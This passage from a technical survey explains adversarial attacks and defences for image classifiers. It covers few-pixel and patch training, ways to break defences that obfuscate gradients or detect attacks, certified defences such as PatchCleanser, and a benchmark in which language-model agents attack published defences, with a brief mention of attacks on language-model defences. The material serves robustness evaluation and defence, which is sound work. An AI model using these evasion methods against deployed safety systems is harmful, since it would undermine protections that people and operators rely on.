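The loss is also much rougher under a pixel limit. A small update to the weights may completely change the worst set of pixels, so the training gradient can jump. The jump can be larger when the old and new worst perturbations are farther apart. For a CIFAR-10 image, two perturbations within an L-infinity budget of 8 are at most 3.5 apart in Euclidean distance, but they can be 26.8 apart if 120 pixels are free to take any colour.

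Fast-LS-l0, a fast method from Zhong and colleagues, smooths the loss in two ways. It adds a term for the unaltered image, as TRADES does, and this term's gradient doesn't jump. It also replaces hard labels, such as 1 for "cat" and 0 for everything else, with soft ones based on the network's own earlier predictions, such as 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". Zhong and colleagues prove that soft labels lower the limit on how fast the loss can change as the weights change, and that the extra term lowers the limit on how far the loss's gradient can jump. The method also adds random noise to the training images.

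| Training on CIFAR-10 | Attack steps | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 20 | 84.5% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| sTRADES | 20 | 89.8% | 61.7% | 5 h 30 min |
| sTRADES with soft labels and noise | 20 | 82.2% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
| Fast-LS-l0 | 1 | 82.5% | 63.0% | 50 min |

Most of the improvement came from soft labels. Adding only soft labels to one-step sAT gave 29.3%, while adding only the unaltered-image term gave 2.6%. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, the fast method took about 44 hours and sAT took 325.

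The fast method reduces ordinary accuracy by about seven points compared with plain sTRADES. The robust accuracy figures may also be too high. The newer attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reduced sTRADES's robust accuracy to 58.0%, and that paper did not test the fast method.

### Training against patches

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik built an inner attack for printed patches in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2020). It slides a plain grey rectangle over the training image, keeps the position that gives the highest loss, and runs PGD on the colours inside the rectangle, limited only by the valid range. The network then trains on the altered image with the correct label.

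Trying every position is slow because a 50-by-50 rectangle fits into a 224-by-224 image in 30,625 places. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist positions.

Wu and colleagues tested the trained networks on three known attacks: patterned glasses frames that fool face recognition, stickers on stop signs, and adversarial patches. Ordinary adversarial training with PGD gave little protection against these, and training on rectangles gave much more. The glasses frames are not rectangles, so the training carried over to at least one other shape. But all three attacks, like the rectangles, cover a limited area with strong colours, and the networks were not trained on a faint blur across a large part of the picture.

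### Would any of this stop lens dots?

Neither Li and colleagues nor Zolfi and colleagues tested their lens stickers on a network trained to resist attacks.

The usual training may not help much. In the earlier example of a red dot over blue sky, the blue value at the centre of the dot fell by 0.24, about 15 times the usual ImageNet budget. Such a change is also smooth, whereas PGD can push neighbouring pixels in opposite directions.

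Fog is a rough stand-in for a sticker on the lens, since both put a smooth, translucent layer over the picture. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog, Croce and colleagues report 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and only 22.0% to 38.8% for three networks trained against L-infinity attacks. They also report that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, so fog may be an unusually bad case. Still, a high place on the leaderboard may not indicate how well a network handles a dirty or tampered lens.

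A defender could use Li and colleagues' blending formula to generate attacks during training. Their full grid search would be far too slow to repeat for every batch. It would be faster to start with random dots and improve them with a few gradient steps.

### Training against several attacks at once

The main limit of adversarial training is that resistance to one kind of change often doesn't carry over to another. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) conclude that no single defence covers every attack. For example, training against L-infinity or L2 attacks left CIFAR-10 networks almost defenceless against 20-pixel changes.

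Some resistance carries over to other attacks when the threats overlap. Wang and colleagues trained only against L-infinity attacks, yet their largest network beat the previous best results for networks trained this way by 14.2 points against L2 attacks and 12.9 points against L1 attacks. An L2 change of length 2, the size they tested, is about 0.005 per value when spread evenly over a photograph, which is well within the L-infinity budget, but changing a pixel from black to white far exceeds that budget. The network's design also matters. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes, mainly to the first layers, improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks even more than to the one used in training.

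The direct way to train a network to resist several kinds of attack is to run each of them on every training image. Suppose an L-infinity attack gives a loss of 0.5, a few-pixel attack 0.7 and a patch 2.0. Training can use the worst of these, 2.0, or their average, about 1.07. Using the worst concentrates training on the attack the network handles least well, while using the average takes all three into account. Either way, each attack adds computation, and the network has to stop relying on any feature that at least one of the attacks can reverse, so its accuracy on unaltered images is likely to fall further.

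Both versions need a list of attacks in advance. *Auto-ART* describes an alternative called continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender updates a trained network as new kinds of attack appear. One method adds a penalty on the logits during these updates. The approach suits a defender who can retrain quickly, but it does not protect against the first use of a new attack.

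## Testing whether a claimed defence holds

When an attack fails on 80% of a network's test images, the network may be robust on those images, or the attack may have searched badly, and the 80% figure doesn't distinguish between the two. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one working attack refutes a claim of robustness, whereas a defender has to show that no attack within the threat model can succeed. Without a certificate proving that a prediction can't change, the best evidence for a defence is that capable people tried hard to break it and could not.

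### Signs that an attack is not working

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a faulty attack:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step one. The many-step attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. An attacker with the weights can do everything a black-box attacker can, so extra knowledge should never hurt.
- The success rate stays below 100% with no limit on the size of the change. Such an attacker could replace the whole picture with one from another class.
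- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Network C in the AutoAttack comparison showed one of these signs. It kept 32% to 40% accuracy under the two versions of Auto-PGD, which use gradients, but only 20% under Square Attack, which doesn't use them.

The test with no limit only needs to let each pixel move by 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, because that is enough for the attacker to turn any picture into the same plain grey. A classifier with ten equally common classes can then be right at most about 10% of the time, so an attack that leaves accuracy well above 10% has missed this solution, which requires no search.

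*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested a defence for a classifier of MNIST digits. In the defence's original evaluation, attacks did not bring accuracy to zero even with a budget larger than the usual 0.3. In the retest, trying a few thousand random changes to each digit brought accuracy below 50% at the usual budget. The classifier made random choices internally and misread even unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake.

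If running an attack for more steps doesn't make it more successful, it may have found the most damaging change to the image, or it may have got stuck before finding it. Running an attack that doesn't use gradients can help show which happened.

### Three ways to obfuscate a gradient

Defensive distillation masked the network's gradients through its training method. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradients that a defence's design necessarily makes useless, whether or not its designers intended this, and they found three kinds.

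Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. Pixels of 0.46 and 0.47 both become 0.5, so the derivative is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixel. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this by running the real defence forwards but replacing the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Here the attacker can treat rounding as if it left the pixel unchanged. If the correct class's logit has a slope of 3 at 0.5, the attacker uses 3 as the gradient and darkens the pixel. Once the pixel drops below 0.45, it rounds to 0.4 and the logit falls by about 0.3.

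Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices for each picture. One defence resized the picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels wide. An attacker can use expectation over transformation, the method behind the printed turtle, which averages the gradient over a random sample of these arrangements at each step. This avoids having to attack all of the roughly 12,500 possible arrangements, which the defence's designers thought was computationally impossible.

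Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the picture through a long chain of computations, because the chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the steps. A hundred slopes of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred of 1.1 to about 14,000. Gradients this small or large are of little use in guiding a search. The attacker can use BPDA again, or search over a different set of variables that bypasses the chain.

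Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. The table gives four examples.

| Defence | Obstacle | Accuracy in the defence's own tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
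|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the picture from patches of clean ones, and similar clean-ups | Shattered and stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the picture towards more typical ones | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

"Completely" slightly overstates the result for PixelDefend, which kept 9% accuracy under attack. Another of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its creators told Athalye and colleagues that they hadn't intended it as a defence.

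The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and their reported results held up. Adding an obfuscating component to adversarial training could even weaken it. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the new attack cut this to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The combined network had trained against a weak attack, so it had learned to resist only that attack.

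### Why adaptive tests also failed

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any defence papers tested against one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. All but one of the teams behind the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

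Tramèr and colleagues' attacks required no new techniques. They were consistently simpler than the original testers' attacks, and usually used gradient descent with a better-chosen loss. Many of the original testers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own defence. Others had written complicated objectives that were hard to optimise.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, obfuscated its gradients on purpose. In the version tested, each layer of the network kept the largest tenth of its outputs and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture changed which outputs were kept, so the loss consisted of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. Running PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40 made the loss fluctuate wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

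Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture at each step, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 steps, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 13.1% to 0% for the basic version and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack takes about two million gradients per picture, but a defence that only slows attacks down doesn't make the network more robust. Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computing power.

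Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the tests of the thirteen defences didn't support the claims made for them, but not that the ideas behind the defences are worthless. They also argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen.

### Attacking a classifier and its detector together

Some defences try to recognise adversarial examples and reject them. The attacker then has two goals, a wrong label and no alarm. The direct approach is to put the detector's score into the objective and maximise

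L(x′, y) − λ × max(0, D(x′) − τ),

where L is the classifier's loss, y the correct class, D the detector's score, τ the score that sets off the alarm and λ the weight on avoiding it. The second term is zero below the alarm level, so the search doesn't waste effort on making the picture look even more innocent. The tester can try several values of λ, as Carlini and Wagner did with their constant c.

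Papernot and colleagues total the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and an isolated white speck raises this total by 4. To adapt the saliency-map attack, a tester could subtract from each candidate pair of pixels' saliency score a multiple of what changing the pair would add to the total. Filling in a corner with a white pixel that has two white neighbours and two black ones adds nothing, because it removes two sharp edges and creates two. The adapted attack would therefore tend to thicken existing strokes instead of scattering specks.

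Choosing a different goal sometimes works better than adding a penalty. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a detector called The Odds are Odd, which assumes that random noise upsets adversarial examples more than ordinary pictures. It compares the predicted class's lead over each other class, measured in logits, with and without noise:

score = lead without noise − average lead with noise.

A high score sets off the alarm. These invented figures show how standard attacks get caught if the alarm level is 2.

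| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Attacked with PGD | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Attacked with Carlini and Wagner's method | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |

PGD pushes the classifier's confidence abnormally high, while Carlini and Wagner's method stops so close to the decision boundary that noise often changes the label. The original testers also tried PGD averaged over noise, which makes the label more stable under noise but still produces abnormally high confidence. Even a perfect optimiser would fail with that objective, because the detector catches the image that maximises it.

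Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary picture x* from another class and made the attacked picture's logits z match its logits, by minimising

‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖².

A picture with ordinary logits has ordinary confidence. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the pictures, compared with the 71.4% its designers had reported. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the new objective over noise, detection fell to 0%, below the rate of false alarms on ordinary pictures. They expect the attack to be less effective if the classifier behind the detector is adversarially trained, because such a network's logits are hard to match.

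*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of several weak detectors were not much harder for an adaptive attacker to beat than the individual detectors.

### A detector from 2026

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests batches of pictures instead of single ones. Its detector compares each batch with a set of clean pictures, using the outputs of the classifier's second-to-last layer. It checks whether these outputs are unusually spread out or bunched together, and whether they change unusually when it adds random noise to the pictures. To set the alarm level, it pools the batch with the clean pictures, splits the pool at random many times, and finds the difference that only 5% of the splits exceed.

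They ran an adaptive test with their own version of PGD, which raised the classifier's loss while lowering the statistic that the detector measures. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 batches that the detector flagged when every picture in the batch was adversarial, with a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Statistic | 10 pictures, ordinary PGD | 10 pictures, adaptive | 50 pictures, ordinary PGD | 50 pictures, adaptive |
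|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 100 | 18.6 | 100 | 61.4 |
| Response to noise | 48.6 | 38.8 | 100 | 91.4 |
| Both combined (USAD) | 100 | 81.8 | 100 | 100 |

The spread statistic's detection rate fell from 100% under ordinary PGD to 18.6% under the adaptive attack, so a test with ordinary PGD alone would have been very misleading. The combined detector held up far better than either part. This may be because hiding one symptom makes the other worse, or simply because the combined statistic is harder to optimise. Only further attacks by other people can settle this. A reviewer would also want to know how often the adaptively altered pictures still fooled the classifier, which these detection rates don't show.

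An attacker could also mix adversarial pictures with clean ones. USAD raised the alarm only 35.0% of the time when a batch contained ten pictures attacked by ordinary PGD and 40 clean ones, and a single adversarial picture would be even harder to detect. At the chosen setting, about one clean batch in 20 causes a false alarm, and harmless changes in the incoming pictures can also trigger one. USAD is therefore better suited to warning a service of a sustained attack than to protecting a car that must not misread even one sign.

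### Checking the attack code

An attack can also fail because of its software. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine networks, mostly with default settings and with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture. They found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

Their score compares each attack with the best result that any of the attacks found for each picture. They plot accuracy against the budget ε and measure the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. If A is the area for the attack, A* the area for the best results combined, ρ the accuracy without an attack and ε₀ the budget at which the combined attack brings accuracy to zero, then

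optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

With ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 0.1, A = 0.045 and A* = 0.03, the score is (0.09 − 0.045) / (0.09 − 0.03), or 75%. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero. Sheatsley and colleagues rank their 576 attacks similarly, but also count how much computation each attack needs.

The same attack could score very differently in different software. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD with an L1 limit scored 90.9% with its creators' code and 26% in a library called ART, whose default of five random starts used up the allowed passes too soon. On ImageNet, with an L-infinity limit, the creators' code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. The creators' code used the cross-entropy loss by default, while that library used the DLR loss. A defender who tested with a weaker implementation could overestimate a network's robustness without realising it.

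Many of these gaps reflect default settings under a fixed limit on passes, so a low score doesn't mean the attack itself is weak. No attack averaged 100% across the networks, which is another reason to combine several.

### Letting language models do the attacking

Researchers can now test Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents built on language models can break published defences. An agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a budget, and has to produce adversarial versions of the pictures. An earlier version of the paper counts a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its accuracy without an attack.

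The benchmark has 51 implementations of real defences from 46 papers, and 24 tidied-up defences from a self-study course. The team picked out 211 suitable papers with public code, but could not get most of the programs to run after a few hours' work on each.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

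These are the most recent published scores, from July 2025, and current agents probably do better. In March 2025 the best score on real defences was 21%, from Claude Sonnet 3.7. It got 31 of the 51 defences to accept a picture and return class scores in the required form, and obtained gradients from 22. It made FGSM work on 13 and a many-step attack work on 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first step, most often because the defence altered the picture with complicated code that was hard to convert into the required form. None of the models tested in March broke any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library.

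A successful attack in the benchmark doesn't prove that a defence is ineffective, because the team may have run some defences with poor settings. A failed attack is even weaker evidence that a defence is robust, and an agent's failed attack is no better evidence than a person's.

### Whether newer models are harder to test

Image classifiers are comparatively easy to test because the size of a change and the resulting label can be checked automatically. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers studying attacks have turned to large language models before solving even the simple problem of small changes to images. They consider the new problems harder and less clearly defined. For example, an attacker can type anything, and people may disagree about whether a reply is harmful.

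*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive testing of language-model defences as worse than the testing of image-classifier defences was a decade earlier, and reports breaking twelve well-known defences fully or substantially. *Claudini* (2026) is more hopeful about testing. Its agents invented attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, and it proposes such automated research as the minimum test for any defence. This would make the attacks used in testing stronger, but it wouldn't settle what counts as a successful attack.

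### A checklist for reviewers

1. Write the claim as one testable sentence that gives the data, the budget, what the attacker knows and the accuracy. Check that the budget fits the real threat, since a claim about faint changes to every pixel says little about stickers or dots on a lens.
2. Get the code and trained weights, and reproduce the accuracy on unaltered images.
3. List every part of the defence that rounds, makes random choices, repeats a computation or rejects inputs. Plan how the attack will handle each one.
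4. Run the attack code on an undefended network, where it should succeed almost every time. If it doesn't, try another library.
5. Run a standard set of attacks, such as AutoAttack for faint changes or sparse-AutoAttack for a few pixels. Add steps and random starts until accuracy stops falling.
6. Run an attack without gradients directly on the defended model. Attacks transferred from another model are a poor substitute, because Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best usually succeed less than half the time.
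7. Plot accuracy against the budget. The curve should fall steadily and reach zero.
8. Write an adaptive attack on the whole defence, starting with the simplest objective. Check that a picture with a perfect score on that objective would both fool the classifier and escape any detector.
9. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. If two attacks each fool the network on a different half of the images, its robust accuracy is 0%, not 50%.
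10. Compare the result with plain adversarial training on the same network, to see whether the new component adds anything.
11. Ask someone with no stake in the defence to attack it. If the defenders then change it, start again from step 3.

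## Guarantees against few-pixel and patch attacks

A certificate is a proof that no change within the threat model can alter the classifier's correct answer for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's accuracy against the worst possible attack, and robust accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound. Suppose that, out of 100 test images, a proof covers 50 and the best known attack fools the network on 30. The network's accuracy against the worst possible attack is then between 50% and 70%. The other 20 images are unresolved, since a better proof might certify them or a better attack might break them.

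A certificate for eight changed pixels doesn't rule out failure with nine, or with a faint change to every pixel. Certified accuracy is also only an estimate of how the classifier will do on new pictures, which may differ from the test set.

### Voting on copies with most pixels removed

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, certify classifiers against few-pixel attacks by hiding most of the image. Randomized ablation works as follows:

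1. Keep k of the image's d pixels, chosen at random, and replace the rest with a marker for "no information".
2. Classify the result with a network trained on such images.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and return the label with the most votes.

An attacker who changes ρ pixels can affect a copy only if it keeps at least one of them. The chance of that is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Every other copy is identical to one made from the clean image, so it gets the same label. The attack can therefore raise or lower any class's share of the votes by at most Δ. A class with more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes on the clean image keeps its majority whatever the attacker does.

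For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, 45 of them kept and 8 changed, the chance that a copy keeps none of the changed pixels is

739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 ≈ 0.62.

The first changed pixel must be one of the 739 removed, the second must be one of the remaining 738, and so on. Δ is then about 0.38, and the top class needs about 88% of the votes.

There are more than 10⁷³ ways to choose the 45 pixels, so Levine and Feizi sample them. For each image, they classify 1,000 copies to find the leading class and another 10,000 to estimate its share. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

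With 45 pixels kept, the classifier was 96.7% accurate on MNIST, and more than half of the test digits were certified against changes to up to 8 pixels. A black-box attack needed a median of 31 changes on a sample of 275 digits. The true median number of changes needed to fool the classifier is probably between 9 and 31.

Keeping more pixels makes each copy easier to classify but more likely to contain a changed pixel. The table shows the trade-off on ImageNet, where the same network design without this defence is 76.15% accurate. The last column follows from the formula, because Δ has to stay below 0.5 even if every copy gets the same label.

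| Pixels kept, of 50,176 | Accuracy | Median certificate, correctly classified images | Highest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.75% | 63 pixels | 69 pixels |
| 1,000 | 61.00% | 33 pixels | 34 pixels |
| 2,000 | 62.50% | 16 pixels | 17 pixels |

The medians are already close to the maximum, so a better network could hardly raise the certificates of a typical image that this one classifies correctly. It could still classify more images correctly.

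### Tighter bounds and faster proofs

Requiring a majority is stricter than necessary when the other votes are divided among many classes. Levine and Feizi give a second condition, that the top class leads the runner-up by more than 2Δ. With Δ at 0.38, a class with 80% of the votes fails the first test but passes the second if the runner-up has only 2%. However, the second test requires the defender to estimate the shares of all the classes at once, which makes each estimate less precise.

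In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) tighten this condition slightly. Each exact vote share is a whole multiple of 1/C(d, k), so they can round their estimates in the defender's favour. The rounding makes a negligible difference in practice because there are so many possible selections.

More importantly, they proved that the bound is tight for a single predicted label, so this method can't certify more changed pixels without using some further fact about the network. They also estimated the vote shares better, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet against five changed pixels from 58.6% to 60.8%. If the correct label only has to be among the top three, certified accuracy is 69.2%.

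A different way of dividing up the pixels gives larger certificates. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, train many small models, each on a separate set of pixels, and have them vote on the class. Changing one pixel can alter only one vote. If the correct class wins by 30 votes to 5, twelve changed pixels can at worst make it 18 to 17. Their median certificates were 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on MNIST, compared with 10 on both for earlier methods. Their method was also up to 3,000 times faster, and it covers some tampering with the training data.

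These methods all build a new classifier, whereas a verifier tries to prove that an existing network is safe. This is hard because an MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) presents CoVerD, a verifier that covers these sets with larger blocks of pixels. Proving that no change to a block of 20 pixels can alter the label also proves it for all 15,504 sets of five pixels in that block. CoVerD cut the average verification time by a factor of up to 5.1.

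Most fast verifiers compute linear bounds on the network's outputs, and these bounds are loose for few-pixel attacks. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, derived tighter bounds that made the leading verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests. *FocusBranch* (November 2026) uses a bound that adds up only the largest pixel effects the attacker's budget allows. Suppose the correct class leads by 2.5, the attacker may change three pixels, and the three largest possible reductions in that lead are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The lead stays at 0.5 or more, however many other pixels have smaller effects.

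### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

A patch that fills 2% of an ImageNet picture covers about 1,000 pixels, far more than randomized ablation can handle. But Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) point out in *PatchDEMUX* that a patch is a special case of a few-pixel attack that is easier to defend against, because the changed pixels lie together. A 32-by-32-pixel square fits into a 224-by-224 picture in only 37,249 places.

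Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use this to protect any image classifier. They choose a set of masks so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask has to be p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions in each direction, s is 33 and each of the 36 masks is 64 pixels wide. The defence then works as follows:

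1. Classify the picture under each mask in turn. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks as a second mask. If all the resulting labels match the label from the first mask alone, return that label.
3. If no mask passes step 2, return the most common label from step 1.

The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. To see why this is enough, let M be a mask that covers the patch. With M in place, the attacked picture is identical to the clean one. The defence could return a wrong label in only three ways, and each is impossible:

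- **All labels agree on a wrong class in step 1.** The label under M is correct, so they cannot all be wrong.
- **A mask with a wrong label passes step 2.** Adding M as the second mask hides the patch. The result is a clean picture under two masks, which the classifier labels correctly, so the labels disagree and the mask fails.
- **Step 3 returns a wrong class.** The most common label is then wrong, so step 2 must have tried M. With M in place, every second mask gives a clean picture under two masks and the correct label. M would have passed, and the defence would have returned the correct label before reaching step 3.

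Certifying a picture takes 666 classifications, one for each of the 36 masks and one for each of their 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs. In ordinary use, 36 classifications are enough when all the labels agree.

With a vision transformer as the classifier, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet test pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, wherever it was placed. Accuracy without a patch was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. Each picture took about 0.67 seconds on average. A faster version with fewer, larger masks took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of pictures.

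The guarantee depends on the defender's estimate of the patch's size, shape and number. On 500 test pictures, allowing for a less predictable attacker lowered certified accuracy even when the total patch area stayed the same:

| What the attacker may add | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| One square covering 1% | 68.2% |
| Any one rectangle covering up to 1% | 49.8% |
| One square covering 2% | 63.2% |
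| Two squares covering 1% each | 45.8% |

If a patch is too large for any mask to cover, the proof does not apply. A sticker on a road sign takes up more of the picture as a car approaches, so the defender has to allow for its size at the shortest distance.

### A single round and its missing proof

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report 75.5% certified accuracy on the same ImageNet test with only one round of masking. They assume that the defender knows the patch's size, and they use masks that cover every possible patch position six times. If the labels predicted for the masked images disagree, the method returns a class that appears exactly six times, or the most common class if no class does.

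The paper's four theorems show that the masks cover the patch, but none shows that this vote returns the correct label. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch give the correct label, and so does one mask that hides only part of it. The correct class then appears seven times, not six. If all the other masks give one wrong class, the vote returns that class. Until someone proves that the paper's certification procedure excludes such cases, the 75.5% is not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

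Agreement under single masks does support a weaker guarantee. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain that it certifies detection, meaning that any patch that causes a wrong label also sets off a warning. An earlier such defence, Minority Reports, reached 74.3% when Xiang and colleagues tested it against a 2% patch. However, an attacker can make such a system raise warnings constantly, which is a serious problem if no person is there to take over.

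The single round takes more classifications than PatchCleanser in the 2% test, although Lyu and colleagues present it as needing much less computation. Its number of classifications grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square, but its masks are smaller and much more numerous. By their formula, the test needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666 classifications.

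### Masks that hide a speed limit

PatchCleanser works only if the classifier can recognise a picture with parts missing. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that this is a problem for traffic signs. They tested a small network and a ResNet-50 on German signs, with a square patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of the pictures for the small network and 4.8% for the ResNet-50.

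The defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs because masks over the middle of a sign cover the digits, and a 30 then looks like an 80. On the small network, each of the four central masks caused an error rate of 50% to 59%, compared with about 3% for a mask at the edge. A single wrong label among the 666 is enough to lose the certificate.

Their remedy, published in November 2026, is to train the network on pictures covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on masks near the centre. The masks and the proof stay the same, so the guarantee still holds. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. With the defence running, the ResNet-50's accuracy on unattacked signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

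The defended ResNet-50 was 85.7% accurate under an actual attack, so its accuracy against the worst possible patch on these pictures is between 60.0% and 85.7%. It is probably far below 85.7%, because Saxena and colleagues designed the patches against the undefended network.

The improvement over PatchCleanser may also be smaller if its networks are trained as Xiang and colleagues trained theirs, on pictures with random squares cut out. The comparison networks here had no such training. The test used 2,000 pictures, one training run per network and only digital patches. The threat model also excludes RP2, the best-known attack on road signs, because its two bars covered about 19% of the sign in the physical test of August 2026.

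### Certifying a picture that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificates apply to clean test pictures with known labels. A deployed system receives pictures without labels, and some may already contain a patch. The operator could instead check whether the network's own answer stays the same under every pair of masks, but this check fails when a patch has changed the answer, because covering the patch changes it back. The defence may still recover the correct label, but it cannot certify that label.

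*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this with up to four masks at once. If the network gives the same label under every pair of masks, the method treats the picture as clean. It then certifies that label if the network also gives it under every set of three masks. If the labels differ between pairs, the method looks for a mask that might be covering a patch. It certifies the label under that mask if the label stays the same whichever three masks are added.

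The stronger guarantee lowers certified accuracy. The table gives results on ImageNet and also includes PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, for comparison. The last column counts pictures for which MRCert would certify the correct label both without a patch and with every possible single patch.

| Patch width | PatchCURE, certified | MRCert, certified | MRCert, certified with or without a patch |
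|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels (0.5% of the picture) | 63.5% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels (2%) | 53.4% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The researchers attacked 500 pictures with 16-pixel patches. Among the pictures where the attack succeeded, MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1% and PatchCURE for none. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each.

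The proof assumes that each picture is clean or has one patch within the size limit. It guarantees only that the patch has not changed the network's answer, so if the network would misclassify the clean picture, MRCert can certify the same wrong answer.

### Why lens dots fall outside both guarantees

Li and colleagues' camera sticker violates the assumptions of both kinds of certificate. A dot with a radius of 40 pixels covers about 5,000 pixels, or a tenth of a 224-by-224 image, and its blur extends further.

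Randomized ablation that keeps 1,000 pixels per copy can certify a prediction against at most 34 changed pixels. To certify against 5,000, it could keep only six pixels per copy, and no network could recognise a keyboard from six pixels. Six dots that don't overlap would change about 60% of the picture. Even if each copy kept only one pixel, that pixel would have about a 60% chance of being a changed one, so no certificate would be possible.

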